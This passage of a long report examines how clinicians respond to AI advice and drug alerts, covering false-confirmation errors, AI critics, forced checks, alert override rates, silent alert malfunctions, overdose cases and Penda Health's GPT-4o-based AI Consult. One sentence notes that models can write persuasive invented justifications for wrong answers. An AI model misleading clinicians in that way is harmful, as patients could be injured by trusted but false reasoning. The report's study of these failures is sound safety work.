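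A mark should also make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an article on manipulative design in AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. So a typical weight shown beside the 44 kg is better than a link to a growth chart, which a doctor would have to open and read. Like other alarms, marks are sometimes false and take time to check.

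### When the doctor and the model are both wrong

Many disagreement signals compare the model's answer with the doctor's, as the comparison table in the trial by Everett and colleagues did. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, classify the errors that can follow. In a false conflict error, the doctor abandons a correct answer for the model's wrong one. In a true conflict error, the doctor keeps a wrong answer even though the model is right. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong and the doctor takes their agreement as support.

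Their paper responds to a dispute among ethicists about using AI for second opinions. Kempt and Nagel had argued that a doctor needs to take no further steps when the AI agrees, and should ask a second human only when it disagrees. Jongsma and Sand wanted doctors to justify relying on the AI's agreement too. Which side is right depends on how often the doctor and the AI are both wrong, and whether doctors notice.

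In a small experiment reported in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), eleven physicians each assessed ten children with possible recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with its explanation as well. The AI was set up to be wrong in 40% of cases. False confirmation affected 22% of the diagnoses, and no physician questioned the AI's agreement when it first appeared. Adding the explanation led a physician to question the diagnosis in only one of 48 cases. One physician said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

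Explanations may help more with other people and tasks. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of lay people reading radiology reports, found that explanations sometimes led people to a correct answer when both they and the AI had been wrong.

A larger set of results comes from an experiment that Chanda and colleagues published in January 2024. In it, 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that explained its answers. Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024) criticised the original analysis for reporting only overall accuracy in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) then published the full counts in *Reply to*.

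| Physician's first diagnosis and the AI's | Cases | Physician changed diagnosis | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 58 (7%) | 58 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) | 64 (false conflict) |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 359 | 199 (55%) | 160 (true conflict) |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) | 131 (false confirmation) |

If the interface had signalled only disagreement between the physician and the model, the signal would have appeared in 505 of these 1,508 cases. The physician's first diagnosis was wrong in 359 (71%) of those, so the signal would have been well worth attention. But it would have been absent in the 150 cases where both were wrong, which contain 29% of the physicians' initial errors. The interface would have looked the same in those cases as in the 853 where both were right.

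The physicians corrected 13% of the shared errors, not much more than the 7% of shared right answers they abandoned. They made the two diagnoses at least two weeks apart, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a response to the AI.

Shared errors were also more common than they would be if the physicians and the AI erred independently. The physicians were wrong in 33.8% of cases and the AI in 19.6%, so independent errors would overlap in 6.6% of cases, or about 100, which is the estimate Rosenbacke and Stuckler had published. The actual number was 150. The physicians were wrong on 51% of the cases the AI got wrong and 30% of those it got right, although Wies and colleagues describe the two as independent because the physicians answered first. Answering first keeps the AI from influencing the physicians, but both can still misjudge the same misleading lesion.

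The same multiplication supports a prediction by Rosenbacke and colleagues that false confirmation will affect 5% to 30% of joint decisions in practice. The upper end looks too pessimistic for current tools, since it requires something like an AI that is right 50% of the time and physicians who are right 40% of the time. If both are right 80% of the time, the formula gives 4%. But the formula understates the problem if both tend to err on the same hard cases, and it doesn't apply when both rely on the same wrong patient weight.

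Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a pop-up reminder whenever the AI agrees with the doctor, with wording such as "Please be aware that an AI confirmation could potentially be wrong". They had not tested it, but considered harm implausible. Alert fatigue is a reason to doubt that. In the skin experiment, the reminder would have appeared 1,003 times, and in 85% of those cases both the physician and the AI were right. Another suggestion, that the doctor compare the factors behind the AI's diagnosis with their own, is more useful because it could reveal that they agree for different reasons. It would not help with the 660 mg dose, because the doctor and the AI would both name the same weight.

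### Critics and opposing arguments

A second model that checks the first can flag a problem even when the doctor and the first model agree. But it has to detect something they both missed, and models trained on similar text and given the same record may miss the same things. The designer can reduce this overlap by giving the second model a narrower task before it is given the answer, such as checking every number that the answer depends on against the rest of the record.

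The model tests described earlier suggest what to expect from critics, although no clinicians used the critics in those tests. A second model recovered much of the accuracy lost in slanted consultations, but the better of Fox and colleagues' two omission checkers flagged only 36.9% of faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. On the hypothetical ward with 1,000 orders, 20 of them bad, a critic with those rates would catch about 7 bad orders and raise about 61 false objections. This is only an illustration, because orders differ from notes.

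Clinicians then have to tell good objections from bad ones. The physicians in the skin experiment did this poorly, even though they could see the AI's explanations. They changed their diagnosis in 55% of cases when the AI was right to disagree and in 44% when it was wrong. A critic's benefit will depend heavily on how often it is right, because clinicians may not filter out its mistakes.

This is a serious problem for a model assigned to argue the opposite case, often called a devil's advocate, because it opposes right answers too. If such a model had opposed all 1,508 first diagnoses in the skin experiment and the physicians had given way at the same two rates, they would have corrected about 282 of their 509 errors and abandoned about 438 of their 999 right diagnoses. Both effects would probably be smaller in practice, because a physician who knows that the model opposes everything has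 no reason to treat its opposition as evidence.

An opposing argument can still help if it contains a fact the doctor can check. "44 lb is 20 kg, a usual weight for a six-year-old" is useful regardless of its source. A fluent argument without such a fact is riskier, because models can write persuasive cases for wrong answers, such as the invented justifications that swayed GPT-4o. The designer could require the opposing model to cite a specific item in the record, or to report that it found nothing if there is none. The model would then work more like a critic instead of arguing against everything.

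*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a person, rather than an AI critic, to challenge clinicians' decisions. In one part of the simulation, clinicians received unsafe AI advice, and an accomplice playing a bedside nurse followed a script to challenge their decision, whether they had followed the advice or rejected it. A test of an AI critic should also include challenges to both sound and mistaken decisions. If the critic challenges only mistakes, the experiment can't show how many sound decisions clinicians would reverse when challenged.

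Clinicians' time also limits how often these devices can be used. If a model wrote an opposing argument for each of the ward's 1,000 orders and clinicians spent half a minute on each argument, they would need more than eight hours in total. Hospitals would have to reserve such arguments for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

### Forced checks

Forced checks that predate AI include checklists and the diagnostic time-out, a planned pause to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test of forced checks with an AI. The 199 participants were online workers rather than clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

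A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised in a photograph, suggested replacements and explained them. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the most important ingredient and recommended replacing a different one. This is close to a test of bad input, because the AI's reasoning was sensible given its list, but the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph.

Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of its confidence. Others faced one of three forced checks, in which they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or click a button to see it. The button was a light check because participants could answer without clicking it.

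| Share of questions | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose it when the AI was right (estimated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced checks more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The three checks did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forced checks, so participants must have made slightly worse use of correct advice. The estimated loss is roughly 5 points, based on rounded averages.

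If those figures held elsewhere, forced checks would increase the number of right answers only when the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. On a ward where 2% of orders rest on bad input, forced checks on 1,000 orders would fix about 4 of the 20 bad ones and spoil about 49 of the 980 good ones. That could still be worthwhile if the 4 were large overdoses and the 49 meant a short delay while somebody rechecked a dose, but it would not be worthwhile for low-risk orders.

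Users also liked systems with forced checks less, though the evidence is more mixed than later summaries suggest. Participants rated these systems as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but these differences could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

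The benefit also varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct answer had both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forced checks raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. The rise from 3% to 6% among people low in it could be due to chance. Both groups improved at choosing the ingredient to replace, which was the easier part. Clinicians may on average enjoy effortful thinking more than online workers do, though perhaps not when they are tired at the end of a shift.

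Later results in health care are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forced checks failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The checks were least effective for people low in need for cognition. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 to 17 points. Answering first clearly did not protect the doctors from wrong advice, though they might have done even worse without it, since the pilot had no comparison group that saw the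 advice immediately.

The physicians in the ear-infection experiment also answered first, and almost never questioned an AI that agreed with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues nevertheless recommend that doctors always decide before they consult an AI, because other reminders depend on it to work. The mammogram experiments give that advice some support. Kunar and Watson report that in Kunar's earlier work, people missed fewer cancers when the software's boxes appeared after a first look at the image than when they appeared with it.

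The content of the check probably matters more for catching bad input than its strictness. A 30-second wait on each of the ward's 1,000 orders would again take more than eight hours, and it would not direct a doctor to the child's weight. Asking "Have you checked this dose?" is quicker, but a doctor can click "yes" without looking, or check the arithmetic and find it correct even if the weight is wrong. Estimating the child's weight by eye, as proposed in the previous section, takes only a few seconds. If the estimate conflicted with the record, the software could withhold the dose until someone had reweighed the child. The check would then be a hard stop, like those hospitals already use for some orders.

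Even this question has limits. A doctor prescribing from another room may have no better estimate, and should be able to say so. The designer also has to know in advance that weights are a common source of error, but a false line in an old note could be about almost anything. For a mistaken diagnosis, the tool could ask what finding would change the doctor's mind and whether anyone has looked for it. In the reflux case, that might prompt the doctor to order an ECG.

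## Hospital records: ignored alerts and alerts that stopped firing

Hospitals have logged computerised drug warnings for decades. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules rather than language models, but the logs show how clinicians respond over years of ordinary work, which the experiments could not. The logs record that a doctor dismissed a warning, but seldom whether the doctor was right to do so, and they omit warnings that should have appeared but didn't.

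### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Papers on this subject often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) attributes the range to a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg). The range reflects differences between studies, so it isn't an estimate for a typical hospital, and the alerts it covers are at least 20 years old.

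More recent override rates are no lower. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The highest recent rate is in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), where clinicians at a large teaching hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. Clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' own study accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about interactions and allergies, which also puts their override rate above the range Ancker and colleagues quote.

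An overall override rate can hide large differences between alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75%. The worst of these asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications, and it appeared whenever a doctor opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff took no action on 299,523 of its 303,166 appearances.

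### Why an override is not in itself an error

An override is the right response to a false alarm. In the theory section's invented ward, the talkative model raises 114 objections per 1,000 orders, and 98 of them are false, so clinicians who judged every objection correctly would override 86% of them.

Higher rates of ignored objections do cause a loss, however. At 95%, clinicians would act on fewer than six of the 114 objections, and at the Birmingham rate, about one. Even if all of those were correct, clinicians would fall short of the three in eight that the talkative model needs to outperform the quiet one.

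To learn whether real overrides were right, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review the patients' charts afterwards. Poly and colleagues collected the results by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
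| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |

The dose alerts are the closest to a warning about 660 mg for a six-year-old. Reviewers judged 11% to 56% of the overrides of these alerts inappropriate, meaning that clinicians should have heeded the warning. The range for kidney-function alerts should start at 12%, because Poly and colleagues list a study with that result but omit it from their summary.

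Ranges this wide suggest that the share of overrides judged appropriate depends heavily on the reviewers' criteria. Three of the studies covered alerts from about 2009 to 2012, and their reviewers judged 12%, 62% and 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they applied the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

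The 68.2% comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. In the 158 overrides they judged inappropriate, the drug combinations raised the risk of dangerously low blood pressure (45 cases), serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain antidepressants and other drugs (34), and heart damage (26). Clinicians who override less often might have chosen better which alerts to override. These practices had also removed many unimportant alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the rest, a far higher share than in most hospitals.

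The reason a clinician gives for overriding an alert is weak evidence that they considered it. In Birmingham, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

The Birmingham data allow a better test, because 70% of the alerts concerned a drug that the patient had already received. A doctor who knows that a patient tolerated a drug has good grounds to prescribe it again. If doctors were relying on that knowledge, they should have overridden far fewer of the other alerts. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had already received and 98.8% of the rest. The severity of the recorded reaction also made almost no difference. Doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9%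 of the others. Some patients with no record of receiving the drug may have taken it at another hospital, and a doctor may know that a recorded allergy is false. But the rates vary so little that doctors seem to have overridden alerts more from habit than from judgement.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning. If clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, alert fatigue is a likely cause. If they override some types much more than others, they may be misjudging particular risks, and cutting the total number of alerts might not help. Few researchers make this distinction. Of the 22 systematic reviews the paper examined, only one defined a measure of alert fatigue (the number of alerts), and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. The paper recommends measuring alert fatigue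 as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

### What makes clinicians stop responding

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. A hospital whose staff are overloaded should remove useless alerts, while one whose staff are desensitised could change how the alerts look.

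In records from a network of health centres in and around New York City, 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of their reminders. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, and nearly a third of the drug alerts, repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

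Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. If the first relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the clinician would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five, about 10%, or 0.49.

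But ignoring reminders may also lead clinicians to see more of them, and more repeats, because a dismissed reminder is likely to come back at the patient's next visit. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another without changing anyone's alerts, so they can't separate the two effects. An earlier study they cite did remove irrelevant alerts at a children's hospital, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

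Ancker and colleagues found no relationship between workload and acceptance of alerts. But they measured workload by the number of patients and visits in a year, which is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared. Harder conditions also had little effect in the prescribing simulator, but both results are weak evidence that busy clinicians are no worse at responding.

They found no sign of desensitisation either. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians had used the same record system for years, so they may have been tired of its pop-ups before any of the six appeared. An earlier trial of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research did find a decline,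 from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The most useful result for designers is that clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. For reminders, the figure was 87.9%. Repeating a drug alert to a clinician who has already overridden it achieves almost nothing, but repeating a reminder has some value because a patient who refuses a vaccine in October may accept it in December.

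### Reminders, warnings and blocks

Designers can also make an alert harder to dismiss. The strictest form is a hard stop, which prevents the clinician from continuing until the problem is resolved. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that checks prescriptions against fixed rules. In 2024 the software checked about 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions and flagged 123,914 as "irrational", meaning that something such as the dose, quantity or reason for treatment broke a rule.

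| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital assigned each problem a single alert level in advance, so the three groups differ in what was wrong as well as in how the software responded. Doctors may have heeded the warnings more because the warnings were about more serious or more obvious mistakes. The figures therefore don't show that a firmer alert is about 50 or 100 times as effective as a reminder. The figure for mandatory alerts is also nearly true by definition, since the software would not issue those prescriptions unrevised. Tang and colleagues left the level out of their statistical model for this reason, "to avoid tautology".

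The type of problem clearly mattered. Doctors withdrew 67.8% of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those with a questionable reason for treatment. If the second kind appeared mostly as reminders, the problem rather than the format could account for much of the low reminder figure, but not all of it. Even if all 40,674 prescriptions with a questionable reason triggered reminders, at least 11,472 reminders were about something else, and at most 517 of those (4.5%) ended without the prescription being issued. That is still far below 54.2%, although those reminders may also have been about minor matters.

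The warning figure depends heavily on a single drug. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dose rule for a nasal spray, mometasone, in children aged 3 to 11. The system had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew 15,113 of these flagged prescriptions, more than a third of all the prescriptions that the system stopped. Most of them must have triggered warnings, because the other two levels together stopped only 3,838 prescriptions. If all of them did, doctors withdrew about 43% of the prescriptions that triggered the other warnings. The jump also shows that whether a prescription counted as "irrational" depended on the rule in force at the time. Tang and colleagues counted prescriptions that were not issued and did not measure whether patients avoided harm.

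A pharmacist sometimes reviewed the doctor's reason for keeping a prescription. If the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software treated that as approval. Of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist, 295 timed out. A doctor whose prescription went through could easily believe that a pharmacist had checked it when nobody had. The software could avoid this by displaying "not reviewed".

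To isolate the effect of an alert's format, a hospital would have to choose one kind of problem, such as a child's weight far outside the usual range, and randomly vary whether clinicians see a reminder, a warning or a block. It would also have to record when mistaken blocks delayed treatment, which the Shanghai figures do not include.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes two alerts that stopped appearing at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

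One alert was for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland. If a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the software suggested one. In November 2009, somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore declined slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one replaced them.

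The fault lasted more than three years. In February 2013, Wright tried to show this alert while demonstrating the software for a study, but it failed to appear for several test patients. The team fixed the fault the next day. They estimate that the software should have shown the alert about 33,300 times during the malfunction but showed it about 23,500 times, missing nearly 30%. The number of affected patients is smaller because one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly.

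The discovery led the team to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time, which revealed the second silent failure. An alert suggesting lead tests for two-year-olds, which Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Somebody had added two conditions to its rule, apparently by accident, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking. Neither specified which patients it applied to, so the software treated both as false for every child and never showed the alert. Nobody had documented the change or its later removal, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find this out.

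The same paper describes two faults that produced too many alerts, and these had a very different history.

| Fault | Estimated effect | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug code changed (amiodarone) | 9,774 alerts missing | Over 3 years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Conditions added by mistake (lead tests) | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | In a later review of alert counts |
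| Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users complained at once |
| Drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions that he have mammograms and cholesterol tests, and any doctor who opened it could see that something was wrong. The records of patients on amiodarone looked normal, even though the alert to order a thyroid test was missing. Some doctors probably ordered the test from memory without noticing that the alert was gone, and others may have overlooked both the missing alert and the test, so neither group would have complained.

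To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds had them at least once a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each reported by 18 respondents. None was totally confident that their hospital could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not at all confident.

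The sample was small and not representative, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. But the survey probably undercounts alerts that silently stopped firing. Of the 29 respondents, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, nine from ongoing testing, and six from reviewing reports of how the alerts performed. Users mostly report alerts that are wrong or too frequent, so respondents were unlikely to know about most of the alerts that had stopped. PSNet's *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), a US government summary of later work by Wright's group, also reports that users identified most errors.

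*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) adds nine cases from several organisations in which the software ignored how a patient takes a drug. In one, an alert was supposed to suggest treatment for smokers who were not receiving any. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, so the rule excluded anyone on varenicline. In 2021, regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The drug database automatically added the spray to the list of smoking treatments, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the paper's authors discovered the fault because he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and checked his hospital's lists.

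Eye drops caused a similar failure at several organisations. Their software suggested beta-blockers, drugs that protect the heart, for certain cardiac patients who were not taking one. It counted timolol drops, a glaucoma treatment, as a beta-blocker, so it made no suggestion for patients who used only the drops. In a third case, the software did not warn about patients on two blood thinners if one was a tablet and the other an injection, because a setting meant to prevent needless alerts applied to every drug.

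Users' comments exposed three of the nine faults, and all three were false alarms. One doctor who kept seeing advice to monitor drug levels typed "cyclosporine is eye drops!" into the override box. In the silent failures, no alert appeared, so users had no override box to comment in.

In the varenicline and timolol cases, the patient's record and the rule's logic were both correct, but a list linking them had become unfit for use. A language model may be less likely to mistake eye drops for heart treatment, but its checks can fail in other ways. An update may make it less likely to flag a questionable weight, or a change in the record system may stop a child's age from reaching it. Either way, the tool would still produce fluent answers, and clinicians would see no difference.

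### An overdose that two alerts did not prevent

In 2013, software at a San Francisco hospital flagged bad input, but a patient still received 38½ times the intended dose. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*. Salber (2015) retells it in a review, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*.

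A teenager in the university's children's hospital for a colonoscopy was due to take one 160 mg antibiotic pill. A pharmacist had asked the resident doctor to correct her original order to that dose. The order screen kept the unit from the earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram. The resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, and the software took it as 160 mg per kilogram of body weight. This multiplied the dose by the patient's weight, so the resulting 38½ pills implies a weight of about 38.5 kg. Accounts of a 38-fold or 39-fold overdose, or of 39 pills, are rounding the same number.

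In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter says that a doctor and a pharmacist each clicked out of an overdose alert. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". A robot then filled the order, and a nurse covering an unfamiliar ward received the pills. Scanning the pills' bar code could only confirm that they matched the incorrect order.

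The nurse could see that a single dose filled half a cup, which the order did not show. But the patient's mother had told him that he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, which made the number seem less strange. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse later told Wachter she had been thinking "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills". MDedge, a medical news site, reports that staff discovered the error only when the boy complained of anxiety, confusion and feeling "numb all over". He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

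Each person seems to have treated the previous step as a check. The pharmacist received the doctor's order, and the nurse received an order that a doctor, a pharmacist and a robot had already handled. The two people who saw alerts also had reason to expect false ones. Wachter says the hospital's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. He gives the case as an example of alert fatigue.

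A fatal case followed much the same course. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, describes a woman who moved to a rehabilitation facility with papers listing ten times her correct dose of digoxin, a heart drug. Her list of home medicines gave the dose as 0.0625 with no unit, and nobody had checked it. The facility's software did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor correctly converted the dose in her papers to micrograms and ordered 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist received a warning that this exceeded the daily maximum and overrode it without calling the doctor, although hospital policy required a call. The nurse recorded giving the drug as ordered. A model doing the conversion would have made the same error, and any objection to its output would have gone to the same pharmacist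 who overrode this warning.

### Fewer objections, rare blocks and regular tests

The records support limiting how often a tool objects, although nobody has shown how much a limit would restore clinicians' attention. PSNet recommends removing alerts of little clinical consequence, ranking the rest by severity and interrupting clinicians only for severe ones. A programme for primary care doctors in the US Veterans Affairs system that followed this advice and taught doctors to manage alerts reduced alerts only slightly. Some alerts are hard to remove. At the Mayo Clinic, four of the eight most overridden long-standing alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, and PSNet notes that software developers fear liability if they remove a warning and a patient is then harmed.

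Information already in the record can remove many false alarms. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could safely drop 52% to 70% of allergy alerts because the patient has taken the drug before. The lower figure is more defensible because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The 70% includes patients who took it beforehand and may have become allergic because of it. Receiving a drug also doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it, so the software should check for a recorded reaction before dropping the alert.

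Likewise, if a model flags a six-year-old's weight of 44 kg and a nurse reweighs the child and confirms it, the tool should store that confirmation and not repeat the alert until someone enters a new weight. If a doctor only dismisses the alert, showing it to the same doctor again will probably achieve little, as Ancker and colleagues' figures on repeated drug alerts suggest. The tool could instead send the alert to someone who can weigh the child.

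Blocking should be much rarer. The Shanghai hospital used it for 2.8% of its flags, or about one prescription in 750. If the talkative model blocked every order it flagged, it would stop 98 good orders in every 1,000, and some of those patients would need the drug quickly. A block is easiest to justify when almost no correct order could trigger it. The San Francisco dose was 38½ times the intended one, so a limit set at several times the normal maximum would have caught it and affected hardly any other orders. The same limit could have missed the digoxin dose, because that patient's intended dose was far below the normal maximum. It also can't catch a weight in pounds entered as kilograms, since 660 mg is a normal dose for a heavier child. To catch that error, the tool would have to hold the order when the weight doesn't fit the child's age, until someone confirms the weight.

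A hospital can't depend on complaints to find alerts that have stopped firing. Wright and colleagues recommend monitoring how often each alert appears and, after any change, testing all alerts in the live system, not only the one someone meant to edit. They also recommend that someone other than the person who built an alert test it.

A hospital should count a model's objections about weights, doses and diagnoses separately, not just as a single total. If the talkative model stopped catching bad input but kept raising false alarms, its total would fall from 114 to 98 objections per 1,000 orders, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. Separate counts require the tool to record each objection in a fixed category as well as in free text, since a model may word the same objection differently every time.

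Counts can also miss a slow decline like the one in the amiodarone alerts. Somebody found that fault within minutes of trying test patients. A hospital could keep a few fictional patients in a protected part of the live system, including a six-year-old who weighs 44 kg, and have software request a dose for each of them every day. Because a language model may object on one run and not on the next, the software should repeat each request and track how often the model objects. The test should also include a few patients with unusual but correct data, since an update that makes the model object to everything would otherwise pass. The hospital could then notice a drop in correct objections, or a rise in false ones, before a real child's weight is entered wrongly.

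## Field studies of language-model warnings in clinics

Most of the alerts in those hospital logs came from fixed rules. The most closely studied language-model checker in everyday use is AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its electronic records. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool in live visits. AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI funded the study and employs several of its authors.

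### When AI Consult interrupts

AI Consult runs whenever a clinician leaves one of five fields after typing in it: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The software sends the model everything recorded so far in the visit, with a summary of relevant guidelines, details of Penda's setting and examples of each rating. The model returns a colour rating, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

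| Rating | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A green tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing (opening the message is optional) |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

A clinician who acknowledges a red alert doesn't have to change anything. If they change the record, the tool runs again and gives a new colour.

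Penda first tried running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it. An early version also showed nothing when the model had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick so that they would know not to wait.

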